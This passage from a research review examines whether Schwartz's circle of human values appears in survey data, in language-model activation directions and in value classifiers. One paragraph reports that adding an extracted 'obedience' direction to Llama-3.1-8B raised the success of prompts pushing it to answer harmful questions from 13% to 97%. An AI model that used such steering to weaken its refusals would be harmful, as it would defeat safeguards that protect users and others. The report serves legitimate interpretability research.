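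A method called unfolding describes individuals more directly by placing people and values on the same map, where each person should be closer to the values they rate as more important. The method doesn't assume a circle. But if the values do form one, someone close to benevolence has to be far from power, and their ratings should fall and then rise again going around the circle from benevolence. This claim about individuals is stronger than the usual claim about correlations across people, which follows from it but implies nothing about a single person's ratings.

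In an earlier unfolding analysis of centred ratings from the first five samples in the table above, the values lay on a circle in every sample, with the people scattered inside. The scoring could have produced this pattern. To turn ratings into distances, the researcher subtracts them from a constant, and Borg and Bardi warn that a large constant makes all the distances nearly equal. The program can then place the values in a circle with the people bunched in the middle, almost regardless of the ratings. Centred ratings have no natural constant, whereas raw ratings can be subtracted from the top of the scale ("very much like me"), so that the highest rating becomes a distance of zero.

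Borg and Bardi therefore repeated the analysis with raw ratings. For the 69 British students, a two-dimensional map showed no circle. A three-dimensional map did show one, with the values in nearly the predicted order. The ten values lay almost exactly in a plane, which accounted for 97% of their spread, and their positions in it correlated at 0.96 with those from the centred analysis. The third dimension mostly reflected how people used the scale. People with higher average ratings were closer to the plane, with a correlation of −0.84 between average rating and distance from it. The other samples gave similar results, and the four larger groups of values were always in the predicted arrangement.

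This is probably the best evidence that centring doesn't create the circle. It also shows that one circle can describe the ratings of many individuals, although the program fits the positions of the values to everyone at once. It doesn't show that a person who starts to pursue power will care less about universalism. To test that, researchers would have to follow people over time or watch them make choices.

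### Similar meanings or competing motives

Coelho and colleagues' study of meaning avoids the problem of centring because most of its tasks didn't involve importance ratings. They rotated, flipped and rescaled each map to match the positions of the four larger groups on Schwartz's map, then scored the match, with 1 being perfect.

| Task | People | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 specific values | 109 | 0.86 |
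| Rate the similarity of Schwartz's ten values, Britain | 111 | 0.89 |
| The same, Brazil | 69 | 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare the 57 with the four larger groups | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place the 57 on the theory's two axes, Britain | 167 | 0.73 |
| The same, Brazil | 86 | 0.72 |
| Sort the 57 into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange the 57 on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

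The match was best for the two main oppositions. When people rated 16 values, every value that should have been on the opposite side of the circle was there. The order within the larger groups was less accurate. Pleasure swapped places with independence, and security swapped places with tradition and conformity. These errors hardly affect the score, because the target had only one position for each group.

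The two-axis task is weaker evidence because participants first read a summary of Schwartz's theory. Even so, British participants put eight of the 57 values on the wrong side of an axis, including wisdom and true friendship, which they placed towards self-enhancement. Brazilian participants misplaced nine.

The circle failed most clearly in pile sorting, where the values formed a single line from social to personal. Coelho and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to the method, because some people make only a few large piles, which hides finer distinctions. But when people arranged the values freely on a screen, conservation still partly merged with self-transcendence, so the contrast between social and personal values may really be the most obvious difference in meaning.

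The people who arranged values on a screen also rated how important each value was to them. The map from their arrangements and the map from their ratings correlated at 0.74. The square of this is 0.55, so a little under half of the variation in one map is not shared with the other. Of the 152 people, 90 produced an individual arrangement that matched Schwartz's significantly better than chance.

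These results support the circle, but they are also consistent with survey answers partly following the wording of the questions, in which case neighbours on the circle are partly synonyms. Two values can also seem similar in meaning but conflict as motives. Coelho and colleagues give the example of a doctor who earns money by saving lives and so comes to see wealth and helpfulness as similar. The same doctor could still find that the two conflict when deciding whether to give money to a beggar.

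Developers usually build learned value spaces from text, which shows what values mean and which ones people discuss together but contains less evidence of what people give up for them. Since meaning alone reproduces the two main oppositions, finding those oppositions in a model's embeddings is weak evidence that the embeddings represent conflicts between motives.

The relation between openness and self-enhancement is a better test. People who sorted values into piles nearly merged the two, but in the 104-country study the importance ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated on average. A space that puts them close together may reflect the difference between personal and social values instead of the circle. It could also reflect a population in which the circle is flat, so this test needs ratings from the people the system will serve. A developer who wants angles to represent conflict would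 do better to fit them to choices in which people had to give up one value for another.

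## Whether language models already contain the human structure

If a language model has already learned the value circle from text, a developer could measure the angles between values instead of choosing them. Several research groups have looked for the circle inside models, and their results seem to conflict. Some found opposed values pointing in opposite directions, while others found them pointing in similar directions, or found that every pair of values overlapped. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers subtracted before measuring the angles.

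### Twenty value directions compared with a perfect circle

Abootorabi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used Schwartz's 19 values plus objectivity, which they treat as another part of universalism. Their dataset has 26,428 samples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Almost all the samples come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with values. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the answer expressing the value. A language model wrote the neutral answer.

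Twenty values spaced evenly around a circle are 18 degrees apart, so two values separated by $k$ steps should have this cosine:

$$T_k=\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

The predicted cosine is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues compared these predictions with the measured cosines for all 190 pairs of values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order.

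The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions. The last column shows by how many percentage points steering increased how often the base model chose the answer expressing the target value.

| Method | How it finds a direction | Match with circle, base | Match with circle, instruction-tuned | Steering gain, base |
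|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | Breaks activations into simpler features and averages the differences | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Averages the differences between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotates activations towards that average difference | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Moves activations in small steps towards those of answers expressing the value | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
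| BiPO | Trains a vector on preferred and rejected answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Trains a vector to make the desired answer more likely | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Estimates the effect of one small training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering | Averages the activations for answers expressing the value | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

The directions found by comparing activations had some of the circle's order. BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, which are optimized on the model's output, produced directions without that order, although BiPO and OPT steered the model about as well as most of the other methods.

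Even the best match is moderate. The ordinary correlation for sparse activation steering was also 0.51, so the ideal circle accounts for about 26% of the variation in the measured cosines. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, when they all come from the same 20 directions. But the result was fairly stable, at 0.45 with a new set of texts and 0.44 after a model reworded every question and answer.

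The target is imperfect, which could make the models look less human than they are. It assumes equal gaps between values and places universalism next to self-direction, but in the survey data from 49 cultural groups, the gaps were uneven and benevolence was next to self-direction. A model whose value directions matched those respondents exactly would therefore score below 1. Comparing the directions with the human correlations would be a better test.

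Overlap between the texts used for different values could also make the models look more human than they are. The 9,324 arguments produced about 25,500 samples, so each argument is an example of almost three values on average. If people often gave the same argument two labels, such as personal security and societal security, the directions for those two values would be similar partly because they came from the same texts. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by choosing arguments with a single label where possible. The match fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse activation steering and from 0.46 to 0.32 for contrastive activation addition. Only about half the samples in this test had a single label, so using only single-label samples might lower the match further. However, the match for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so part of the drop may come from the different mix of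 texts.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Within each family, larger models matched the circle better. With contrastive activation addition, the match was 0.25, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 in Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, it was 0.13, 0.30 and 0.41.

Size predicts scores less well across model families. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 0.38, slightly below the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion. Such small differences are hard to trust, because the paper gives two scores for the same method on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 and 0.50, without explaining the difference. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in the most capable models.

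Instruction tuning lowered the match for every method in the table, but Abootorabi and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of only one model. Yu and colleagues studied moral foundations in seven such pairs and found no uniform effect. They measured how well each foundation's direction separated Reddit posts about that foundation from non-moral posts. Instruction tuning weakened the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, but strengthened it for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity (also called purity) in Mistral-7B. Separating posts differs from arranging values in a circle, but these results make it risky to assume that instruction tuning always erodes value structure.

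An instruction-tuned model can also keep some of Schwartz's circle of values. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied his ten values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 26,334 questions from real conversations with chatbots. The model answered once without being told to prioritize any value and once with an instruction to prioritize a particular one. Another model judged which answers expressed the value. The researchers then compared the average activations of the answers that did and did not express it, which gave each value an unprompted direction and a prompted one. From these two, they extracted the direction that they had most in common.

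Two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions. They would explain about 22% for ten random directions in such a large space, so the value directions lie fairly close to a plane. This doesn't show that they form a circle, since three tight clusters would also lie close to a plane.

Han and colleagues therefore rotated and scaled the map to fit Schwartz's circle, which gave an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four larger groups of values. If the fit used one point per group, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because four random points, rotated, flipped and rescaled to fit the corners of a square, reach an R² of 0.5 on average, and about a third of such sets reach 0.6. The result for the ten single values is more informative, because they fit significantly better than random arrangements. The differences between the prompted and unprompted directions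 did not form a circle, so the method does not produce one from every set of directions.

### Can centring explain the conflicting results?

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a less human pattern in Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023. For each of Schwartz's ten values, GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text shows someone acting on the value and the other shows someone in the same situation acting against it. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of text and used its direction as the value direction.

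Keeping the situation the same in both sets of texts makes a large difference. When GPT-4o wrote the texts for and against security separately, words such as "digital" and "financial" were common in the first set but rare in the second. A direction learned from those texts would partly represent computers and money.

Values from the same larger group had similar directions, as Schwartz's theory predicts. But some opposed values also had similar directions, including security and self-direction, which are exactly opposite each other on the ten-value circle. Jin and colleagues concluded that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of humans.

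Another explanation is that all ten directions share a large component, as raw survey ratings do. If this component made up 60% of each direction's squared length and the rest formed a perfect circle, security and self-direction would have a cosine of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Centring the directions would reveal that these two are opposed.

Jin and colleagues don't mention centring, and their texts make a common component likely. They asked GPT-4o to highlight each value's importance and suggested a satisfying conclusion, so the texts for different values may share an uplifting tone. When they decoded the value directions of a newer Llama model into words, "inspiring" was among the top ten for both stimulation and universalism. Recalculating their cosines after centring would show whether the conflict with Schwartz's theory remains.

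Centring can also make concepts look opposed when their original directions overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the directions of six moral foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) without centring them. For each foundation, a linear probe learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences with similar length, structure and topic. In the small open model OLMo-2 1B, the cosines between the 15 pairs of directions at one representative layer ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 and averaged 0.26.

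If we subtract the average of the six directions from each one, all 15 cosines become negative, ranging from −0.14 to −0.30. Their average becomes −0.20, which is the $-1/(k-1)$ that centring produces for any $k$ vectors of similar length, with $k = 6$ here. The signs of the cosines therefore depend on whether we centre the directions, and they don't show that all moral concerns are compatible or that they all conflict.

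The studies also differ in what each direction contrasts:

| Study | Contrast | Centred? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abootorabi and colleagues | Answers expressing a value and neutral answers | Yes | Partial circle with opposition |
| Han and colleagues | Answers that do and do not express a value | Yes, as a standard part of principal component analysis | Partial circle |
| Jin and colleagues | Acting on a value and acting against it | Not mentioned | Similar values close, but some opposed values also close |
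| Reblitz-Richardson | Moral sentences and matched neutral sentences | No | Positive overlap between all pairs |

Centring can therefore explain much of the disagreement about whether cosines are positive or negative. It can't explain the partial circle because, as with survey ratings, it changes the order of the cosines much less than their signs. On this evidence, some models contain a rough version of the human value order, but the size and sign of any one cosine are a poor guide to whether two values conflict.

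### What the common component might be

Subtracting a common component makes sense if it comes from the extraction method, but could remove something important if it represents a real feature of values. To test whether any contrast with neutral text produces the overlap found among moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment. Their average cosine was 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations.

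The moral overlap is therefore not an automatic result of using neutral text, but it may not be specific to morality, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the study didn't control for emotional content in general.

The overlap was much larger when all the non-moral concepts used the same set of 40 neutral sentences. Their average cosine rose to 0.53, which is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Let $a$ and $b$ represent two unrelated concepts and $n$ the neutral text, and suppose the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The contrasts $a-n$ and $b-n$ then have this cosine:

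$$\frac{(a-n)\cdot(b-n)}{\|a-n\|\,\|b-n\|}=\frac{n\cdot n}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=0.5$$

A developer who contrasts every value with the same neutral text could therefore find an angle of about 60 degrees between unrelated values. In that case the common component comes entirely from the method, so centring is the right correction.

Prompts can add a different common component to value directions. When Han and colleagues subtracted each value's unprompted direction from its prompted direction, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. They suspected that the differences represented obedience to instructions, so they added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B while asking it harmful questions. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate of prompts encouraging the model to comply from 13% to 97%. A direction extracted by telling a model to value tradition may therefore partly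 represent obedience to instructions.

Value directions could also share a general idea of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In another set of 68 sentences, the same actions took place near objects ranging from cheap to expensive.

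People rated these kinds of goodness almost independently. Their moral ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with each of two measures, their grammar ratings and the objects' actual prices. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with its grammar ratings and 0.73 with its price ratings. The grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" received an average grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

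The model's grammar ratings depended on morality, but its moral ratings were almost unrelated to how grammatical people found the sentences. Larger models were no less prone to this confusion. It appeared mostly in open models, while some closed models also confused morality with price. For GPT-5.4 nano, the correlation between morality and price was 0.46.

Cho and colleagues then measured how far each sentence's activations lay along separate directions for morality and grammaticality. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two measurements had a correlation of up to 0.75, although this doesn't determine the angle between the directions. The causal evidence is stronger, since the confusion disappeared when the researchers reversed only the activations' component along the morality direction. They reversed this component because removing it had not worked reliably in their validation tests.

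These results suggest that a direction for benevolence could partly represent approval in general. Centring would remove only the part that all the value directions share equally. If the benevolence direction represents approval more strongly than the power direction does, some of that approval would remain after centring and make benevolence look closer to other widely admired values.

### Do moral foundations form the predicted groups?

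Moral foundations theory predicts that the individualizing foundations should be more similar to one another than to the binding ones, though it doesn't predict a circle. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping. The test was weak because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across the layers of OLMo-2 1B.

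At the representative layer, the cosines average 0.265 within the two predicted groups and 0.260 between them, so there is almost no difference to detect. The most common pairing was care and sanctity, which shared a cluster at 10 of 16 layers even though the theory puts them in different groups.

Yu and colleagues also found little support for the predicted groups in their 14 model variants. For each pair of foundations, they measured how well the models' activations separated posts about one from posts about the other. Loyalty and authority were hard to separate in every model, as the theory predicts. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14, and sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12. The paper's abstract describes the models' moral representations as aligned with human judgments. They are aligned in that the directions distinguish posts that people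 labelled differently, but the relations among the foundations did not follow the theory.

Abootorabi and colleagues found a small difference in the predicted direction. They used 200 samples for each of six foundations and grouped care with equality and the remaining four together. With the methods that compare activations, cosines averaged 0.04 to 0.10 higher within groups than between them. They reported no significance test. There are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into groups of two and four, so a test of the kind Reblitz-Richardson used could not give a p-value below about 0.07 for a single model.

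Comparing a model's moral directions with the standard two groups tests whether the model fits the theory, not whether it resembles people. Atari and colleagues didn't find these groups in most of the populations they surveyed, so a model without them could still resemble most people.

### What a measured angle means

All these comparisons assume that the vector a method extracts is the model's own direction for a value. Successful steering doesn't show that it is. Research on the non-identifiability of steering vectors found that adding a random orthogonal vector to a steering vector barely changes its effect. Many different vectors can therefore steer a model about equally well, and the angles between them can differ greatly.

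Suppose the model's true directions for two values are $u$ and $v$, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.5. The extraction method adds a noise vector to each, $n$ to $u$ and $m$ to $v$. The noise vectors also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to both values. The extracted directions have length $\sqrt2$, so their cosine is:

$$\frac{(u+n)\cdot(v+m)}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac{u\cdot v}{2}=0.25$$

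The angle has increased from 60 to about 76 degrees, although the values haven't changed. If both directions contain the same noise vector instead, the cosine is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and the angle is 41 degrees. If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the noise, all these pairs of vectors would steer it the same way. A developer could conclude that the two values are closely related or nearly independent, depending only on the noise.

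Some methods steered well without reproducing the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the trained vectors use shortcuts that change the output without representing the value. Another possibility is that a trained vector could contain the value's true direction along with a large component that doesn't affect the output, which training would do little to remove.

Enough noise would hide the circle. If the noise in each vector were five times as long as the value's true direction, a cosine of 0.5 would shrink to 0.5/26, or about 0.02. Chance produces cosines of about that size in a space with many dimensions, so the order of the pairs would largely disappear. Abootorabi and colleagues also tested how steering one value affects the others, which is a better way to distinguish these explanations.

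Averaging activations doesn't remove all the noise either. Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly resampled the 32 training pairs for each foundation and retrained the probes. At the more stable layers, the new directions had average cosines of just over 0.8 with the original one. If the original directions were about that close to the ones unlimited data would give, and their errors were independent, each measured cosine would be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the true one. The measured average of 0.26 would then correspond to a true value of about 0.41.

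A developer can check for this kind of noise by extracting each direction twice, from separate sets of texts. If the two security directions have a cosine of only 0.6, and so do the two benevolence directions, then a cosine of 0.5 between security and benevolence is close to the maximum that such noisy measurements allow. This check can't detect a bias that affects both sets of texts, such as an uplifting tone or a shared set of neutral sentences. To detect such a bias, the developer would need to change how the texts are written and see whether the angles stay the same.

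## What happens when the circle is built into a model

A developer can build the value circle into a system by hand without first finding it inside a language model. If the circle describes how values appear in text, building it in should help the system, and the true circle should help more than a made-up one. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this most directly in *Beyond Independent Labels*, on the task of detecting which of Schwartz's 19 values a sentence expresses.

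### From separate labels to distances

The usual design treats the values as 19 separate yes-or-no questions. A classifier gives each value a probability and assigns the values that pass a threshold. Training penalizes all wrong labels alike, so mistaking dominance for caring is penalized no more than mistaking it for achievement.

Yeste and Rosso instead number the values from 0 to 18 around the circle and define a distance between values $i$ and $j$:

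$$D_{ij}=\frac{2}{19}\min\big(|i-j|,\;19-|i-j|\big)$$

Taking the minimum gives the shorter distance around the circle. Adjacent values have a distance of 0.11, and values nine steps apart, the farthest possible, have a distance of 0.95. The resulting 19 × 19 matrix explicitly represents which values are opposed, which the hierarchy behind HIVES could not do. Yeste and Rosso count pairs within two steps as compatible and pairs at least eight steps apart as opposed, so each value has four compatible values and four opposed ones.

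Some of these choices are debatable. The order puts universalism next to self-direction, as the original theory did, although the survey of 49 cultural groups found benevolence next to self-direction. Hedonism and tradition are seven steps apart and just miss the cut-off, although Schwartz lists the conflict between them as near-universal.

The data are 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, in a machine-translated English version. About half express no value, and the rest express 1.13 values on average. Societal security appears in 8.6% of sentences and humility in 0.24%. Yeste and Rosso therefore report macro-F1, which counts rare and common values equally. For each value, F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that are found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the 19 values, and a perfect score is 1.

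### Training with a true circle and a random one

The first way to use the distances is to add a penalty during training:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i,j}y_i\,D_{ij}\,p_j}{\sum_i y_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the sentence expresses value $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p_j$ is the predicted probability of value $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a sentence expresses dominance, probability placed on caring now adds a larger penalty than probability placed on achievement.

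This penalty might improve the model even if Schwartz's ordering of the values doesn't help. It discourages every wrong label, and the wrong labels are on average 0.53 away from the right one whatever the order of the values. Yeste and Rosso therefore trained another model with the 19 values shuffled at random around the circle. This version keeps the smooth penalty but loses Schwartz's ordering, so comparing it with the original shows how much the ordering contributes. A third version based its distances on how often two values appear together in the training sentences.

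They trained a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, five times with each method. The circular error in the table is the probability the model assigns to wrong values, weighted by distance on the true circle.

| Training method | Macro-F1 | Circular error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| Penalty from the true circle | 0.296 | 0.131 |
| Penalty from a random circle | 0.295 | 0.127 |
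| Penalty from co-occurrence | 0.295 | 0.127 |
| Soft targets from the true circle | 0.165 | 0.699 |

The three penalties changed macro-F1 by less than it varied between runs. The random circle reduced the circular error slightly more than the true circle did, but neither reduction was statistically significant. These results give no evidence that using the human ordering in training helps, and little evidence that any smooth penalty does.

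The soft targets in the last row made the model much worse. They train it to treat a sentence that expresses one value as partly expressing the values near it on the circle. Even in the mildest setting Yeste and Rosso tried, a sentence about achievement gets a target of 0.90 for dominance and 0.64 for control of resources. But only 11% of the training sentences that express any value express more than one. The same people tend to hold neighbouring values, but those values don't necessarily appear in the same sentence.

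### Choosing a set of labels after training

The second method leaves the trained classifier alone and changes how the system picks the final labels. It scores whole sets of values and chooses the best one:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k y_k u_k+\sum_{i<j}y_i y_j\,(0.1\,N_{ij}-0.2\,O_{ij})$$

Now $y_k$ is 1 if the set includes value $k$, and $u_k$ is how far the value's log-odds lie above its threshold. $N_{ij}$ is a bonus for compatible pairs, largest for adjacent values, and $O_{ij}$ is 1 for opposed pairs and 0 otherwise. (The full formula also penalizes large sets, but tuning set that penalty to zero.)

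The penalty for an opposed pair is mild. If caring has a threshold of 0.30 and the set already contains dominance, caring is added only if its probability is at least about 0.34. In one test sentence, about parties compromising over regulatory reform and women's retirement age, the human label was dominance. The classifier also predicted dependability and concern for all people, both opposed to dominance, and the new procedure removed them.

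| Method of choosing labels | Macro-F1 | Geometry cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 0.2934 | 0.5634 |
| True circle | 0.2943 | 0.5480 |
| Random circle | 0.2935 | 0.5625 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.2935 | 0.5628 |

The geometry cost measures how well the predicted labels fit the circle, and a lower cost means a better fit. It adds up the share of wrong labels opposed to every true value, the share within two steps of a true value, and the correlation between how far apart two values are and how often the system confuses them. The true circle lowered the cost significantly more than the random circle in all five runs. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the gain comes from Schwartz's ordering itself.

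That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the score is calculated from the true circle. The random version pushes labels towards one order but is scored against another. It might have improved just as much if it had been scored against its own circle. Choosing labels this way needs no retraining, so it would take little compute to run hundreds of random circles and score each against its own order.

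Nearly all the improvement in the cost came from its correlation term, which went from −0.137 to −0.154. A procedure that adds neighbours of labels it has already chosen would tend to produce that change, because its new mistakes are mostly close ones. The share of near misses rose from 0.191 to 0.195, and the share of wrong labels opposed to every true value fell only from 0.509 to 0.507. The 0.509 is suspiciously high, since only four of the 18 other values are opposed to any given value. It may be high because any label on a sentence with no true values counts as opposed to all of them, in which case much of the figure has nothing to do with the circle.

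Macro-F1 is a fairer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on any circle. It was 0.0008 higher with the true circle than with the random one, a difference that was not significant in any run. Yeste and Rosso had chosen settings that kept macro-F1 within 1% of its original level on separate validation data, which largely ruled out a loss in advance but still allowed a gain, and no gain appeared. The experiment therefore supports using the human ordering to make predictions conform to Schwartz's theory with almost no loss of accuracy, but not to make them more accurate.

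The circle also had little opportunity to affect the results, since it changed the labels of only about 357 of the 14,569 test sentences. Simpler changes did more on the same corpus. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), the same researchers raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315 by tuning the threshold of a classifier with separate labels, and to 0.332 by combining several classifiers.

Describing the circle in a prompt didn't help accuracy either. When Yeste and Rosso added it to the instructions for Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, the geometry cost fell from 0.576 to 0.563, but macro-F1 also fell, from 0.243 to 0.240.

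### Why opposed values are penalized but not forbidden

People often write about values because they conflict. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, had GPT-4o write questions that would reveal a model's values. One asks whether you would go your own way or conform if you disagreed with your team's plan for a project. The question expresses both self-direction and conformity, which are opposed on the circle. A rule against opposed pairs would force the system to drop one of them and miss the conflict the question is about. A mild penalty would let the system keep both if the evidence for each is strong.

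Even a mild penalty may push predictions in the wrong direction for such texts. The original annotations recorded whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged the two into a single "present" label. Suppose a news report says that a government kept public order by banning a march. Societal security is attained and freedom of action is constrained, as the circle predicts, yet the system penalizes the pair because both values are present. A version that kept the distinction could penalize opposed values only when a sentence presents both as attained.

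Stricter uses of the theory have a different problem, because a model that picks the wrong group of values can't then find the right value. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso first predicted which broad group of values a sentence belonged to, then allowed only values from that group. This didn't reliably improve detection, and the groups were hard to detect. The easiest pair, growth against self-protection, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.58.

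### A verifier that seemed to learn the circle

A model might also learn the circle without anyone building it in. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report this in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* for a system that imitates individual people. A language model proposes several actions, such as replies on Reddit, and a separate network called a verifier picks the one that best fits the person's values in that context.

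The researchers drew on 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare. For each context, they sampled five candidate actions and ranked them by how closely their wording resembled what the person did. The verifier takes the context, an action and the person's scores on Schwartz's ten values. It learns to give the higher-ranked candidate a higher score, and its training objective has no term for the circular arrangement of the values.

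After training, Zhang and colleagues projected the verifier's internal vector for each value onto a plane and read off the order of the values by angle. They then counted how many pairs were in the wrong order compared with Schwartz's circle, rotating the observed order to make this number, $d$, as small as possible. For $N$ values, the score is:

$$1-\frac{d}{N(N-1)/2}$$

A perfect match scores 1. The trained verifier scored 0.75 and the untrained one 0.48.

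Zhang and colleagues left out power and security because measurements of them were unstable. That leaves eight values and 28 pairs, so a score of 0.75 means that seven pairs were in the wrong order. Achievement, the only remaining value from the self-enhancement group, was the most out of place, as it was placed next to self-direction. Hedonism ended up beside tradition, its supposed opposite. The correctly placed neighbours were mainly universalism with benevolence and tradition with conformity.

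A score of 0.75 is also close to chance. A random order gets half the pairs wrong on average, for a score of 0.5, but choosing the best of eight rotations raises the average to about 0.72. Even a reversed order scores 0.57. The formula can't give the untrained verifier's 0.48 for a single order, because with 28 pairs the nearest possible scores are 0.46 and 0.50. Zhang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different calculation, in which case the chance level could differ too. Under the formula as stated, 0.75 is very weak evidence that the verifier learned a circle.

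If the verifier did learn a circle, the circle could have come from the training data. The value scores came from Ye and colleagues' tool, a language model fine-tuned on items from 44 psychological questionnaires and on examples labelled by other language models. When they applied the tool to 791 blogs, its scores already formed a rough version of Schwartz's circle, which they presented as evidence that the tool works. In these scores, people who score high on benevolence also tend to score high on universalism, and a verifier trained on them could place the two values together for that reason alone. Mapping the correlations among the input scores would show how much of the structure was there before training.

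The verifier still served its main purpose, raising the system's accuracy at predicting people's Yelp ratings from 43% to 47%. This gain is evidence that value scores help predict behaviour, whatever their geometry.

### From labelled sentences to a person's values

A system that labels text well has learned how people express values in language, which is necessary for inferring anyone's values from what they write. But a sentence can express a value that its author doesn't hold. One test sentence quotes a call for allied countries to keep up pressure through sanctions, and its correct label is power over resources, though the reporter who wrote it may not care about power.

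The labels also depend on who reads the text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of the 19 values. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of 0.20. This measure runs low when most ratings are zero, as they were here, but some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how much raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. When a model also used each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with that rater's ratings. A single set of "correct" labels therefore hides real differences between readers, and a detector trained on it partly learns the annotators' own values.

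Combining many sentences by one author doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ye and colleagues ran their tool and an older method, which counts value-related words, on the same blogs. The two methods' scores for each of the four larger groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues argue that counting words misses context. That is probably true, but such weak agreement can't confirm that either method measures the blogger's priorities.

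Schwartz's theory concerns people's priorities among values, so single sentences may have been the wrong place to look for a benefit from the circle. Someone who often writes about tradition probably gives stimulation a lower priority, even if no single sentence mentions both. A better test would build the circle into a model that estimates a person's value profile from limited evidence, then compare the estimates with that person's own ratings and choices. The test would need the same random-circle control and a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the circle.

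## Whether orthogonal directions give independent control

Some developers force the value directions to be orthogonal instead of building in the circle, hoping to adjust each value without changing the others. The case for independent value axes depends on this working. When developers steer by adding vectors to a model's activations, simple algebra shows the benefits and drawbacks of orthogonal directions, but not whether the model will behave accordingly.

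### The cost of holding another value still

Let $a$ and $b$ be directions of length 1 for two values, with cosine $c$. The reading on a direction is its dot product with the model's internal state $h$. Adding $a$ to the state raises the reading on $a$ by 1 and changes the reading on $b$ by the cosine:

$$b\cdot(h+a)-b\cdot h=b\cdot a=c$$

To leave the reading on $b$ unchanged, a push has to be perpendicular to $b$. The usual way to get one is projection, which subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along $b$ and leaves $a-cb$. This vector raises the reading on $a$ by only $1-c^2$, so the developer has to lengthen it:

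$$d=\frac{a-c\,b}{1-c^2},\qquad \|d\|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

This is the shortest push that raises $a$ by 1 and leaves $b$ alone.

| Cosine between the values | Length needed to raise $a$ by 1 | Rise in $a$ from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.87 | 2.03 | 0.49 |

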